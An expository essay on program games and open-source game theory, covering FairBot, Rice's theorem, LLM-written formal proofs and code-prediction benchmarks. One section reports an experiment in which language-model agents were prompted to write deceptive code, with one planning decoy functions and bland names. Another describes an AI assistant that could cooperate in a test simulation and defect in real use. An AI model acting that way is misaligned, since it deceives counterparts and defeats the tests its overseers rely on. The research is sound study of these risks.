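# Whether inspected code actually governs an agent's choice

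## What do models of program-reading agents assume?

A program game is a model in game theory in which each player submits a computer program that receives the text of the other players' programs as input and then chooses that player's move. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, largely because programs that read each other can sustain cooperation where ordinary players cannot. The field is also called open-source game theory, after software whose source code (the text a programmer writes) anyone may read. Researchers have used these models to think about bidding agents on the Internet, companies that read each other's bylaws, and, more recently, AI agents that act for different owners.

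In all these cases, one party reads a text and infers what another will do. The model makes this inference safe by stipulating that the text being read is also what determines the other party's action. Real companies sometimes ignore their bylaws, and a server can run different code from what its owner published. Whether the results apply to real cases therefore depends on assumptions in the model's rules, which are easiest to see in the smallest game where reading code makes a difference.

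### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect, and they never meet again. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs, which apply to every example from here on unless other numbers appear. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
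|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the row player more either way, so the row player doesn't need to predict the other's choice. Game theorists say that defection dominates. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

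Tennenholtz's 2004 article *Program Equilibrium*, which gave the field its central concept, describes two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both disks are open than if both are closed, but each would most like to use the other's disk and keep their own closed.

Each player wants to cooperate on condition that the other does. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in *Program equilibrium* that this condition is hard to make precise, because both players move at once and neither can respond to the other's move. Programs offer a way to make it precise.

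### Choosing a program instead of a move

A program game takes an ordinary game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, and puts a second game on top of it. The definition that follows simplifies the one that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give for two players. Both players pick from a common set of programs. For any two programs *p* and *q* in the set, run(*p*, *q*) is the action that *p* outputs when it receives the text of *q*. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, the moves are

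- run(*p*, *q*) for player 1,
- run(*q*, *p*) for player 2,

and each player gets what the Prisoner's Dilemma pays for that pair of moves. The set has to include the programs that ignore their input, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Every program must also stop and output an action, whatever program it faces. Tennenholtz secures this with a small programming language that has no loops, and gives a player who hands in a faulty program a very bad payoff.

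A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, *p* for player 1 and *q* for player 2, such that neither player could earn more by switching programs while the other's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The players in this upper game are the principals, meaning the people, organisations or agents on whose behalf the programs act. A principal picks a program, and the program picks the action. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) likewise distinguishes the game between the designers from the game between the agents they design. The distinction matters because an equilibrium is a claim about the principals' incentives, and the programs may have nothing resembling an incentive. Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, remarks that the best-known program in this literature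 follows a fixed rule and does not calculate expected payoffs.

### The program that cooperates with its copy

That rule fits in two lines:

```
if the opponent's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. The game can give the program its own text for this comparison, or the program can reconstruct the text by quining, a standard technique of self-reference.

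If player 2 submits CliqueBot, player 1 gets 3 by submitting it too, because both comparisons succeed and both programs cooperate. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program finds a mismatch and defects, so player 1 gets 1 with a program that defects and 0 with one that cooperates. Player 1 therefore can't gain by deviating, and by symmetry neither can player 2. Neither player can get the payoff of 5, because that requires defecting against a program that cooperates, and CliqueBot cooperates only with CliqueBot, which cooperates back.

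Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Reading code makes cooperation possible here without making it inevitable.

Several people found the idea independently. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and Howard (1988) did so in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling bounded rationality*, also took up the same setting before Tennenholtz did. The program is brittle. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in recursion theory, the mathematical theory of what is computable. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two programs would have defected against each other. Howard noted that even a few extra spaces can prevent a match.

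This trick can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that the players could reach with some choice of strategies, including random ones, and that give each player at least as much as the worst the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on program games, gave Filan an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. Both figures exceed 1, so some pair of programs sustains this arrangement in equilibrium. The second player's cooperation rate could be as low as one third, at which the first player averages exactly 1.

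Tennenholtz proves the theorem with a single program that every player submits. The program lists each player's part and, for each player, a punishment to use if that player's text differs. Each copy looks up which player submitted it and plays that player's part, so identical texts can produce different moves. Similar theorems exist for repeated games, where players punish a defector in later rounds. In a one-shot game, the programs can punish a deviation because they read it before they move.

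### FairBot

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" because it refuses to cooperate with programs that would behave just as it does but look different. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced under that name, bases its choice on behaviour instead. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

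Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is much less obvious, since each seems to wait for a proof about the other. The argument, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, rests on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic: if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself, and the proof that both programs are looking for exists.

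A FairBot in BASIC can therefore cooperate with a FairBot in another language. A practical version can only search for proofs up to some maximum length, but Critch and colleagues show that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it could have received a payoff of 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and design a successor, PrudentBot, to fix it.

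### Where the text becomes the agent

CliqueBot compares strings and FairBot looks for proofs, but both rely on each player running the program that the opponent reads. In the definition above, player 1's move is run(*p*, *q*) and player 2's is run(*q*, *p*), so *q* is both the text that player 1's program reads and the program that runs for player 2. The model therefore cannot represent a player who shows one program and runs another.

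To model players whose disclosed text may differ from the program they run, suppose player 1 runs *p* but discloses *s*, and player 2 runs *q* but discloses *t*. Their moves are run(*p*, *t*) and run(*q*, *s*). The standard model is the special case where *s* = *p* and *t* = *q*. Without that restriction, player 1's move depends on *t* rather than *q*, so replacing *q* changes only player 2's move. Whatever text player 2 discloses, they therefore do better to run a program that defects, as in the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

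Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each program receives some limited information about its opponent instead of the full text. If both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like, then, leaving aside players who randomise, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the underlying game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The theorem is the clearest evidence that cooperation in these models comes from the link between what a program shows and what it does.

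Most authors put the tie between the code an agent shows and the code it runs in a definition, where it is easy to overlook. Critch and colleagues write their agents in Python, where an agent is a function with a string called `source` attached to it. By definition, the string holds a valid copy of the function's code, and the outcome of a game comes from applying each function to the other's string. Python doesn't enforce this definition. A programmer could attach CooperateBot's string to DefectBot's function in a single line. FairBot would then prove that the program in the string cooperates, cooperate for that reason, and get a payoff of 0 because DefectBot's function defects.

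Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish a program's text from the strategy it denotes because many texts can describe the same strategy, such as texts that differ only in extra spaces. That distinction doesn't address whether an agent runs the text that others read, since a reader could know what a text does when it runs without knowing whether the agent runs it.

In Tennenholtz's own setting the assumption is natural. A single computer receives both programs, compares them as files and executes them as instructions, and he notes that one may view it as a mediator. Two companies that each run their own server have no such mediator and need a substitute. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems imply that rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They list "the perfectly reliable exchange of source code" first among the artificial features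 of their setup. LaVictoire and colleagues add that access to one another's code would be unusual even among artificial agents.

### The four conditions

A program game runs the exact string that was shown, once, and treats its output as the move. Applying the results to a real agent means replacing these rules with facts about that agent. The agent's disclosed program is the text it shows, and its running program is the code that executes when it chooses. The results apply only if four conditions hold.

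- The *identity condition*: the disclosed program is the running program at the moment of inspection. It fails if a seller shows the buyer CliqueBot while the seller's server runs DefectBot.
- The *persistence condition*: the inspected program stays in place, unchanged, until the action. It fails if the server does run CliqueBot when the buyer looks, and the seller installs DefectBot an hour later, before the deal closes.
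- The *control condition*: the inspected program decides every action that matters to the counterpart, so that the principal cannot act around it. It fails if the program orders the delivery and the seller cancels it by telephone.
- The *predictability condition*: a reader of the program can work out what it will do in the case at hand. It fails if the program is genuine, permanent and in full control, but too long or too intricate for the buyer to tell whether it will deliver.

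The first three failures all leave a cooperating buyer with 0 and the seller with 5, but they need different remedies. Even perfect proof of which program a server is running at noon does not protect the buyer if that program is replaced at one o'clock. In acausal trade, two parties without any causal contact would cooperate based on what each infers about the other, so neither receives any program text to inspect.

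Inspected code may not persist, even in experiments that follow the theoretical model closely. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for a series of games. Before writing its next program, each language model could read the code its opponent had used in the previous round, but the opponent was free to rewrite it, so the language model had to plan using code that might no longer be in use. Once play began, the programs themselves did receive each other's current text.

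Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the players' programs is not necessarily the authority that executes the chosen strategies; the programs only determine which strategies to select. This doesn't affect a theorem about equilibrium, because the theory assumes that the selected strategies are carried out. It does matter for the disk space. A program can output "allow", but something then has to open the disk, and if the owner can shut it again, the output amounts to a recommendation. The same gap between selecting an action and carrying it out appears in what Oesterheld offers as a fairly literal application, a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. The published code might be exactly the code in use, and the board could still make a grant by hand.

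Predictability differs from the other three because even a perfect program game does not guarantee it. The rules ensure that the recipient gets the right text, but not that it can use the text to predict what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most ten characters long, that its opponent defects. Its opponent is DefectBot, whose code contains only an instruction to defect. A human reader can see immediately that DefectBot will defect, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so the program cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

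A larger search budget solves that case, but no budget solves every case because, as van der Hoek and colleagues note, whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general. CliqueBot avoids this problem by checking only whether two strings match, without predicting anything. The principals can work out in advance what two copies will do, but they must have settled on exactly the same text, including spaces, before the game begins.

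## Does Rice's theorem rule out predicting a choice from code?

Predictability is the only one of the four conditions that seems to conflict with a mathematical theorem. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can tell from code what every program will do, but a player who faces one particular program often doesn't need such a method. People often misread the theorem as saying that nobody can tell from a program's code what it will do. If that were true, a player would gain nothing by reading an opponent's code, even if the code were genuine.

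### What the theorem states

Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to properties of its text. A simple search can determine whether a program's text contains the word "defect". Whether the program cooperates with FairBot depends on what it computes, because two programs that always give the same output for the same input either both cooperate with FairBot or both fail to. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, there is "no effective general method" for deciding which programs have it. Such a method would be an algorithm that takes the text of any program, always stops, and always gives the right answer.

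A short proof of the case that matters for cooperation starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this for all programs. If one did, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The algorithm would be wrong about that program.

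Now take any program M and build this agent from it:

```
run M
cooperate
```

The agent ignores its opponent. If M stops, the agent reaches its second line and cooperates with everyone. If M runs forever, the agent never makes a move. Suppose a player had a universal test for "cooperates with me" that gave the right answer for every agent. Applying it to this agent would reveal whether M stops. Since this would work for any M, the player could solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no universal test exists.

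If the agent cooperates, a player can still confirm this by running it for long enough. But if M never stops, the player can't establish that by waiting, because M might still stop at the next step.

### Programs that always stop

Every program in a program game has to output an action, so an agent that never moves breaks the rules. An observer can therefore find out what a program does against a particular opponent by running it until it outputs an action. Questions about all opponents remain undecidable. From any program M, one can build an agent that counts the characters in its opponent's text, runs M for that many steps, defects if M has stopped by then, and otherwise cooperates. This agent always moves, and it cooperates with every possible opponent only if M never stops. A test for "cooperates with everyone" would therefore solve the halting problem too. Rice proved the general version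 of this result for functions that give an output for every input.

Nobody can check in general that a program always stops, so the game has to enforce stopping. Tennenholtz does this with a language that has no loops, and a time limit would also work. If the rules treat any program that hasn't answered after a million steps as defecting, one can find out whether a program cooperates by running it for up to a million steps. Complexity theorists have shown that no method is much faster on every program. Two programs can't both predict each other by running the other, because each would have to run the other in full and then act on the result, so each would need more steps than the other.

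Sometimes a player can replace an undecidable question with a stricter one that can be decided. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, wanted to screen out programs whose moves depend on their private random numbers. By Rice's theorem no general test can do that, so they check whether the program accesses those numbers. A program that never accesses them can't depend on them. The check also excludes some harmless programs that read the numbers but don't use them.

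### Two kinds of mistake

Any test that always answers yes or no will be wrong about some programs, but its designer can choose whether its errors lead a player to distrust programs that would have cooperated or to trust programs that then defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who wrongly distrusts a program that rewards cooperation with cooperation ends up in mutual defection and gets 1 instead of 3. A player who wrongly trusts a defector gets 0 instead of 1. Wrongful distrust loses the player more with these payoffs, but often not in other situations. For example, a buyer who pays in advance can lose the full price to a dishonest seller, while a buyer who walks away from an honest seller loses only the benefit of one purchase.

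If FairBot's axioms are sound, it can err only by defecting against a cooperator, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection can err only by cooperating with a defector. The default also affects the code that other people write. A principal who wants FairBot's cooperation has a reason to submit a program that is easy to reason about, while a principal who wants to defect against the second program has a reason to submit code so convoluted that that program finds no proof of defection in time.

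### Searching for proofs up to a limit

The original FairBot searches proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits the proofs to *k* characters. This FairBot checks every possible proof up to that length, so its search always ends. It also never runs its opponent, so two FairBots can't get stuck simulating each other.

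As with the original FairBot, two copies cooperate, provided *k* is large enough. Critch says he saw dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict this result, and all of them, himself included, failed at first.

The argument is the same as before, but it uses Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which covers proofs of limited length. Write p(*k*) for the statement "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". Arithmetic can prove, for all *k* at once, that p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Critch's theorem then implies that arithmetic proves p(*k*) itself for every *k* above some threshold.

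FairBot finds this proof only if it fits within the limit. It fits because the argument treats *k* as a variable, so one proof of fixed length covers every limit above the threshold. Applying that proof to a particular limit adds little more than the characters needed to write the limit down. In binary, 10^100 has only 333 digits, so a limit of 10^100 characters leaves plenty of room. The theorem requires that proofs don't grow too much when the system encodes them as numbers to reason about them. Critch expects practical proof systems to meet this requirement easily.

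The result also covers pairs of programs with different code. Critch calls an agent *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof within a length limit. The limit is *k* plus an allowance *G* that grows with the length of the opponent's code, since longer programs tend to need longer proofs. If *G* grows fast enough, any two such agents cooperate once both limits are high enough.

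Checking every possible proof is far too slow in practice, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 8 × 10^169 texts of just 100 characters. A usable FairBot would need a cleverer way to find proofs, or someone to supply them.

### Simulating the opponent

Running the opponent avoids proofs altogether, but the obvious version fails. If a program runs its opponent against itself and copies the result, two copies will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents this by adding a small probability ε (epsilon) of cooperating outright:

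```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent against this program and copy its move
```

When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε. If ε is 0.05, the chain lasts 20 runs on average and exceeds 100 runs about 0.6% of the time. The last run always cooperates and every run above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In this comparison, each level of simulation corresponds to an earlier round.

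Suppose an opponent cooperates with this program with probability *c*. The program then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*c*, and the opponent averages 1 − *c* + 4*q* − *cq*. The opponent gets 3 by always cooperating and 1 + 4ε by always defecting, which is 1.2 if ε is 0.05. If ε is at most one third, the opponent can't average more than 3 with any value of *c*, so two copies of the program form an equilibrium. Unlike FairBot, which never cooperates with DefectBot, the program occasionally does. It also usually fails to stop if its opponent runs forever, so it depends on the rule that programs must stop.

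With three players the chain becomes a tree, because each run may have to simulate two opponents. Cooper and colleagues calculate that each run then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, the process finishes only about one time in nineteen. They solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the sequence without some of its first entries, so it runs fewer levels than the program that started it. The process then stops with probability 1, but the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of levels, so the average running time is infinite when ε is small.

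Simulation has one clear advantage over proof, which is that a player can run a program without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible.

### Attaching a proof

The proof of undecidability needs an agent built around an arbitrary program M. A principal who benefits from being predictable has no reason to submit such an agent. They can choose a simple program, for which there may be, in Rice's words, "special methods for particular functions". If the program must be complicated, they can attach a proof of what it does.

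Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is routine, because a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The reader therefore doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. A programmer who doesn't know which programs will read theirs can't prove "cooperates with you" separately for each reader, but can prove a general property, such as Critch's G-fairness.

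Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most people to write. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, and that large projects often took experts years. Language models have quickly made such proofs easier to produce.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of vericoding, in which a model receives a precise specification of what a program must do and writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The models usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny. Dafny and Verus leave much of the routine logic to automatic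 solvers, while Lean generally needs a more explicit proof. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

In results reported in May 2026 for VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the programs correct on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 programs (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a second run, a cheaper model tried each theorem first, and the average recorded cost fell to $0.48.

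The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Claude could revise each proof up to 40 times using Lean's feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, giving it up to ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 in total. The published Verus proofs may have been in its training data, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

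Other benchmarks show a similar jump. On *AlgoVeri*, a 2026 vericoding benchmark of 77 classical algorithms, Google's Gemini-3 Flash had a success rate of 40.3% in Dafny. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) settled all 77 in Lean, though their system only had to prove or refute fixed statements. They then built a harder test from new statements about Rust programs. With 30 minutes for each statement, the same system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases and 31.0% of the explicit contracts, so a principal still can't count on a proof for any given program.

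Verifying larger software is also becoming feasible. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). They concern the compiled code, which is the instructions that a processor executes. A proof about source code applies to those instructions only if the compiler, which translates the source code into them, preserves the program's meaning. Verified compilers come with a proof that they do this, and *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported one such compiler to Lean in six weeks.

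### Proofs of the wrong property

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its stated conclusion, but that conclusion may have little to do with what the reader cares about. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny. The checker accepted 99.1% of the results on one set of tasks. Of those, 94.7% contained no formal claim about the program's output, and only 1.9% contained a claim that referred to the separate specification. A claim can be meaningful without such a reference, but a program with no claim about its output has passed only more basic checks, such as whether it stops.

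Weak specifications cause the same problem. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification. In their own system, every proof refers to the specification, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs in two sets of Rust tasks failed hidden tests. Tan trained a model using the checker's verdict as the reward, and its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that gain came from programs that satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended problem.

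The checker can also be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug in Lean. Such a bug can let a checker accept a proof of something false. The post recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by an AI.

A player can guard against most of this by writing the statement and leaving only the proof to the other side. Serbanuta and colleagues did this with their AI agents, rejecting any proof whose theorem differed from the original by even one byte or that used axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. In a program game, one line is enough to state that this program outputs "cooperate" when it receives that text. A buyer who wants proof that a seller's program will deliver the goods must first define delivery precisely, which is harder to automate. In the VeriContest tests of May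 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from a plain description 92% of the time, but an adequate specification only 48% of the time.

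## How well can choices be predicted from code in practice?

A buyer who has the seller's true code, but no proof of what it will do, can still predict its choices by reading or running it, though either prediction may be wrong. Researchers have measured how often language models make mistakes when they read programs, and game theorists have worked out what a player gains by running an opponent's program before dealing with it.

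### Reading a strategy

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a benchmark called SPARC to test how well language models predict a program's choices from its code. It consists of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they took from Axelrod, a Python library for research on the game. The programs average 76 lines, and the longest has 278. A language model sees the code of one strategy and predicts whether that strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers got the correct answers by running the matches.

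Many of these strategies are famous, so a model might recognise a name without following the code. To prevent this, the researchers made a second version without comments or meaningful class names, and a third in which random strings replaced nearly every name. These are the percentages of correct predictions for some of the models:

| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names scrambled |
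|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Even the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was wrong about roughly 29 of the 239 masked programs, and about 38 when all names were scrambled. Whether a model could reason before answering affected accuracy much more than the names did. Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss when it had to answer immediately.

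The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 strategies that use random numbers. Even a reader who understands the code perfectly would make some of these errors. For example, a strategy that defects with a probability of 5% in each round has about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting, so predictions of whether it will defect in that time will often be wrong.

SPARC's question is also easy because the opponent does the same thing every round. Two programs that reason about each other can be much harder to predict, even if each is only a few lines long. One example is FairBot with a proof limit playing against a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The outcome was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues settled it in 2026 with a proof they checked in Lean.

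### Newer models and longer runs

Much stronger models have replaced the ones in SPARC. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the harder task of predicting a program's exact output without running any code. It used 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, each with one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. In one case, a loop runs for 5 steps on the first input and 1,002 on the second, for which the correct output is 251502.

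The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly predicted 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the long ones. When it had to give the values of several variables partway through a long run, it got 65.5% right. With minimal reasoning, it got only 46.2% right on the short runs it answered. All the models did poorly on some programs. On 30 inputs to a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the other models answered none correctly.

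These scores aren't comparable with SPARC's, because guessing rarely produces an exact output but is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question. The models also had to answer without running the program. A real buyer could run it on a computer and would get the right answer in every one of these cases.

Reading code is more useful for questions that no number of runs can settle, such as whether a program stops on every input. No algorithm can answer this question for every program, but current models answer it well for many actual programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) scored models by the rules of SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. With extra computation at test time, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only one specialised tool, PROTON, scored higher.

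### Code written to mislead

The Axelrod strategies weren't written to fool anyone, but a seller who intends to defect has a reason to make the code hard to read. The seller could do so in ways that SPARC doesn't test, because SPARC's scrambling changes names but not the program's structure. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) applied four kinds of rewriting that preserve a program's behaviour, and found that models became worse at predicting its output.

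Names in code can also be false. In a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) planted wrong names in scrambled code and asked the model to make the code readable again. The model sometimes described the logic correctly but kept the wrong name in the same answer. A buyer can protect against this by scrambling all the names before reading. Judging by SPARC, this lowers a strong model's accuracy by only a few percentage points.

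Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also looked for deceptive code in their experiment with language models that could rewrite their programs between matches. The model Kimi K2 played both sides, for ten matches of ten rounds each. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

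Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The prompt for the third group included a reminder that opponents would see their code and the line "you can try to mislead them with your code's logic or presentation". GPT-4o then classified the programs. Feints, meaning code that seemed mainly designed to mislead, were rare except among the deceptive agents.

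One deceptive agent in the Coin Game had worked out that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, give the helper functions bland names, and describe the program in a comment as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it submitted had no decoy and no such comment. It used a bland name, `score_after`, but the loop that tries each move and computes the opponent's reply was visible.

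The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. They took some points from the cooperative agents, as did the agents that simply maximised their score. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. The score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive type could persist, depending on the starting mix.

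This is weak evidence that deceptive code gives no advantage. After the first match, the programs used the opponent's text much less and relied more on its past moves, which a misleading function name can't change. Ten rounds also give a player time to retaliate, whereas one successful deception is enough in a one-shot game. The experiment also tested only one model, and newer models write and read code better.

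In a 2013 tournament, human programmers entered programs that received each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). The organisers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to run their opponents' code.

### Running the agent first

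Running a program takes time and money, so a player will want to skip it when possible. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, work through an example. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer simulate the AI first, and she then trusts it only if it cooperates in the simulation. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

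| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks away and both get nothing. Simulation does not solve this completely. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and Alice could save $7,000 by not simulating, but then Bobble would defect again.

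The two sides can reach an equilibrium in which each varies its choice. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so the expected loss from blind trust (7% of $100,000) equals the price of a simulation. Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly otherwise, so a defecting AI earns Bobble a sixth of $150,000 on average, the same $25,000 it gets by cooperating. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Both do much better than without simulation, although Alice still loses her savings about 1.2% of the time.

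Lowering the price of a simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. At $1,000 she still simulates five times out of six, but Bobble defects only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, she does better to walk away. The old equilibrium is also still possible at $7,000, because Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation if she expects Bobble to defect almost every time.

All of this assumes that the AI can't tell it is in a simulation, or can't act on that knowledge. In a program game this assumption holds automatically, because a program receives only its opponent's text. An AI assistant usually receives much more, such as the date, account balances and replies from other computers. If any of these looks different in the programmer's test, the AI can cooperate there and defect when real money is at stake.

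### Randomness that the simulator can't foresee

Alice's simulation also has to show which action the AI will take. If the AI decides by a random draw that she can't reproduce, she learns only the odds of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make simulation worthless.

In their version, cooperation earns each side $20,000, defection moves $100,000 from Alice to the AI's owner, Bob, and a simulation costs $2,000. If the AI cooperates with probability *p*, Alice earns an average of 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) thousand dollars by trusting it. This is positive when *p* is above 83.3%.

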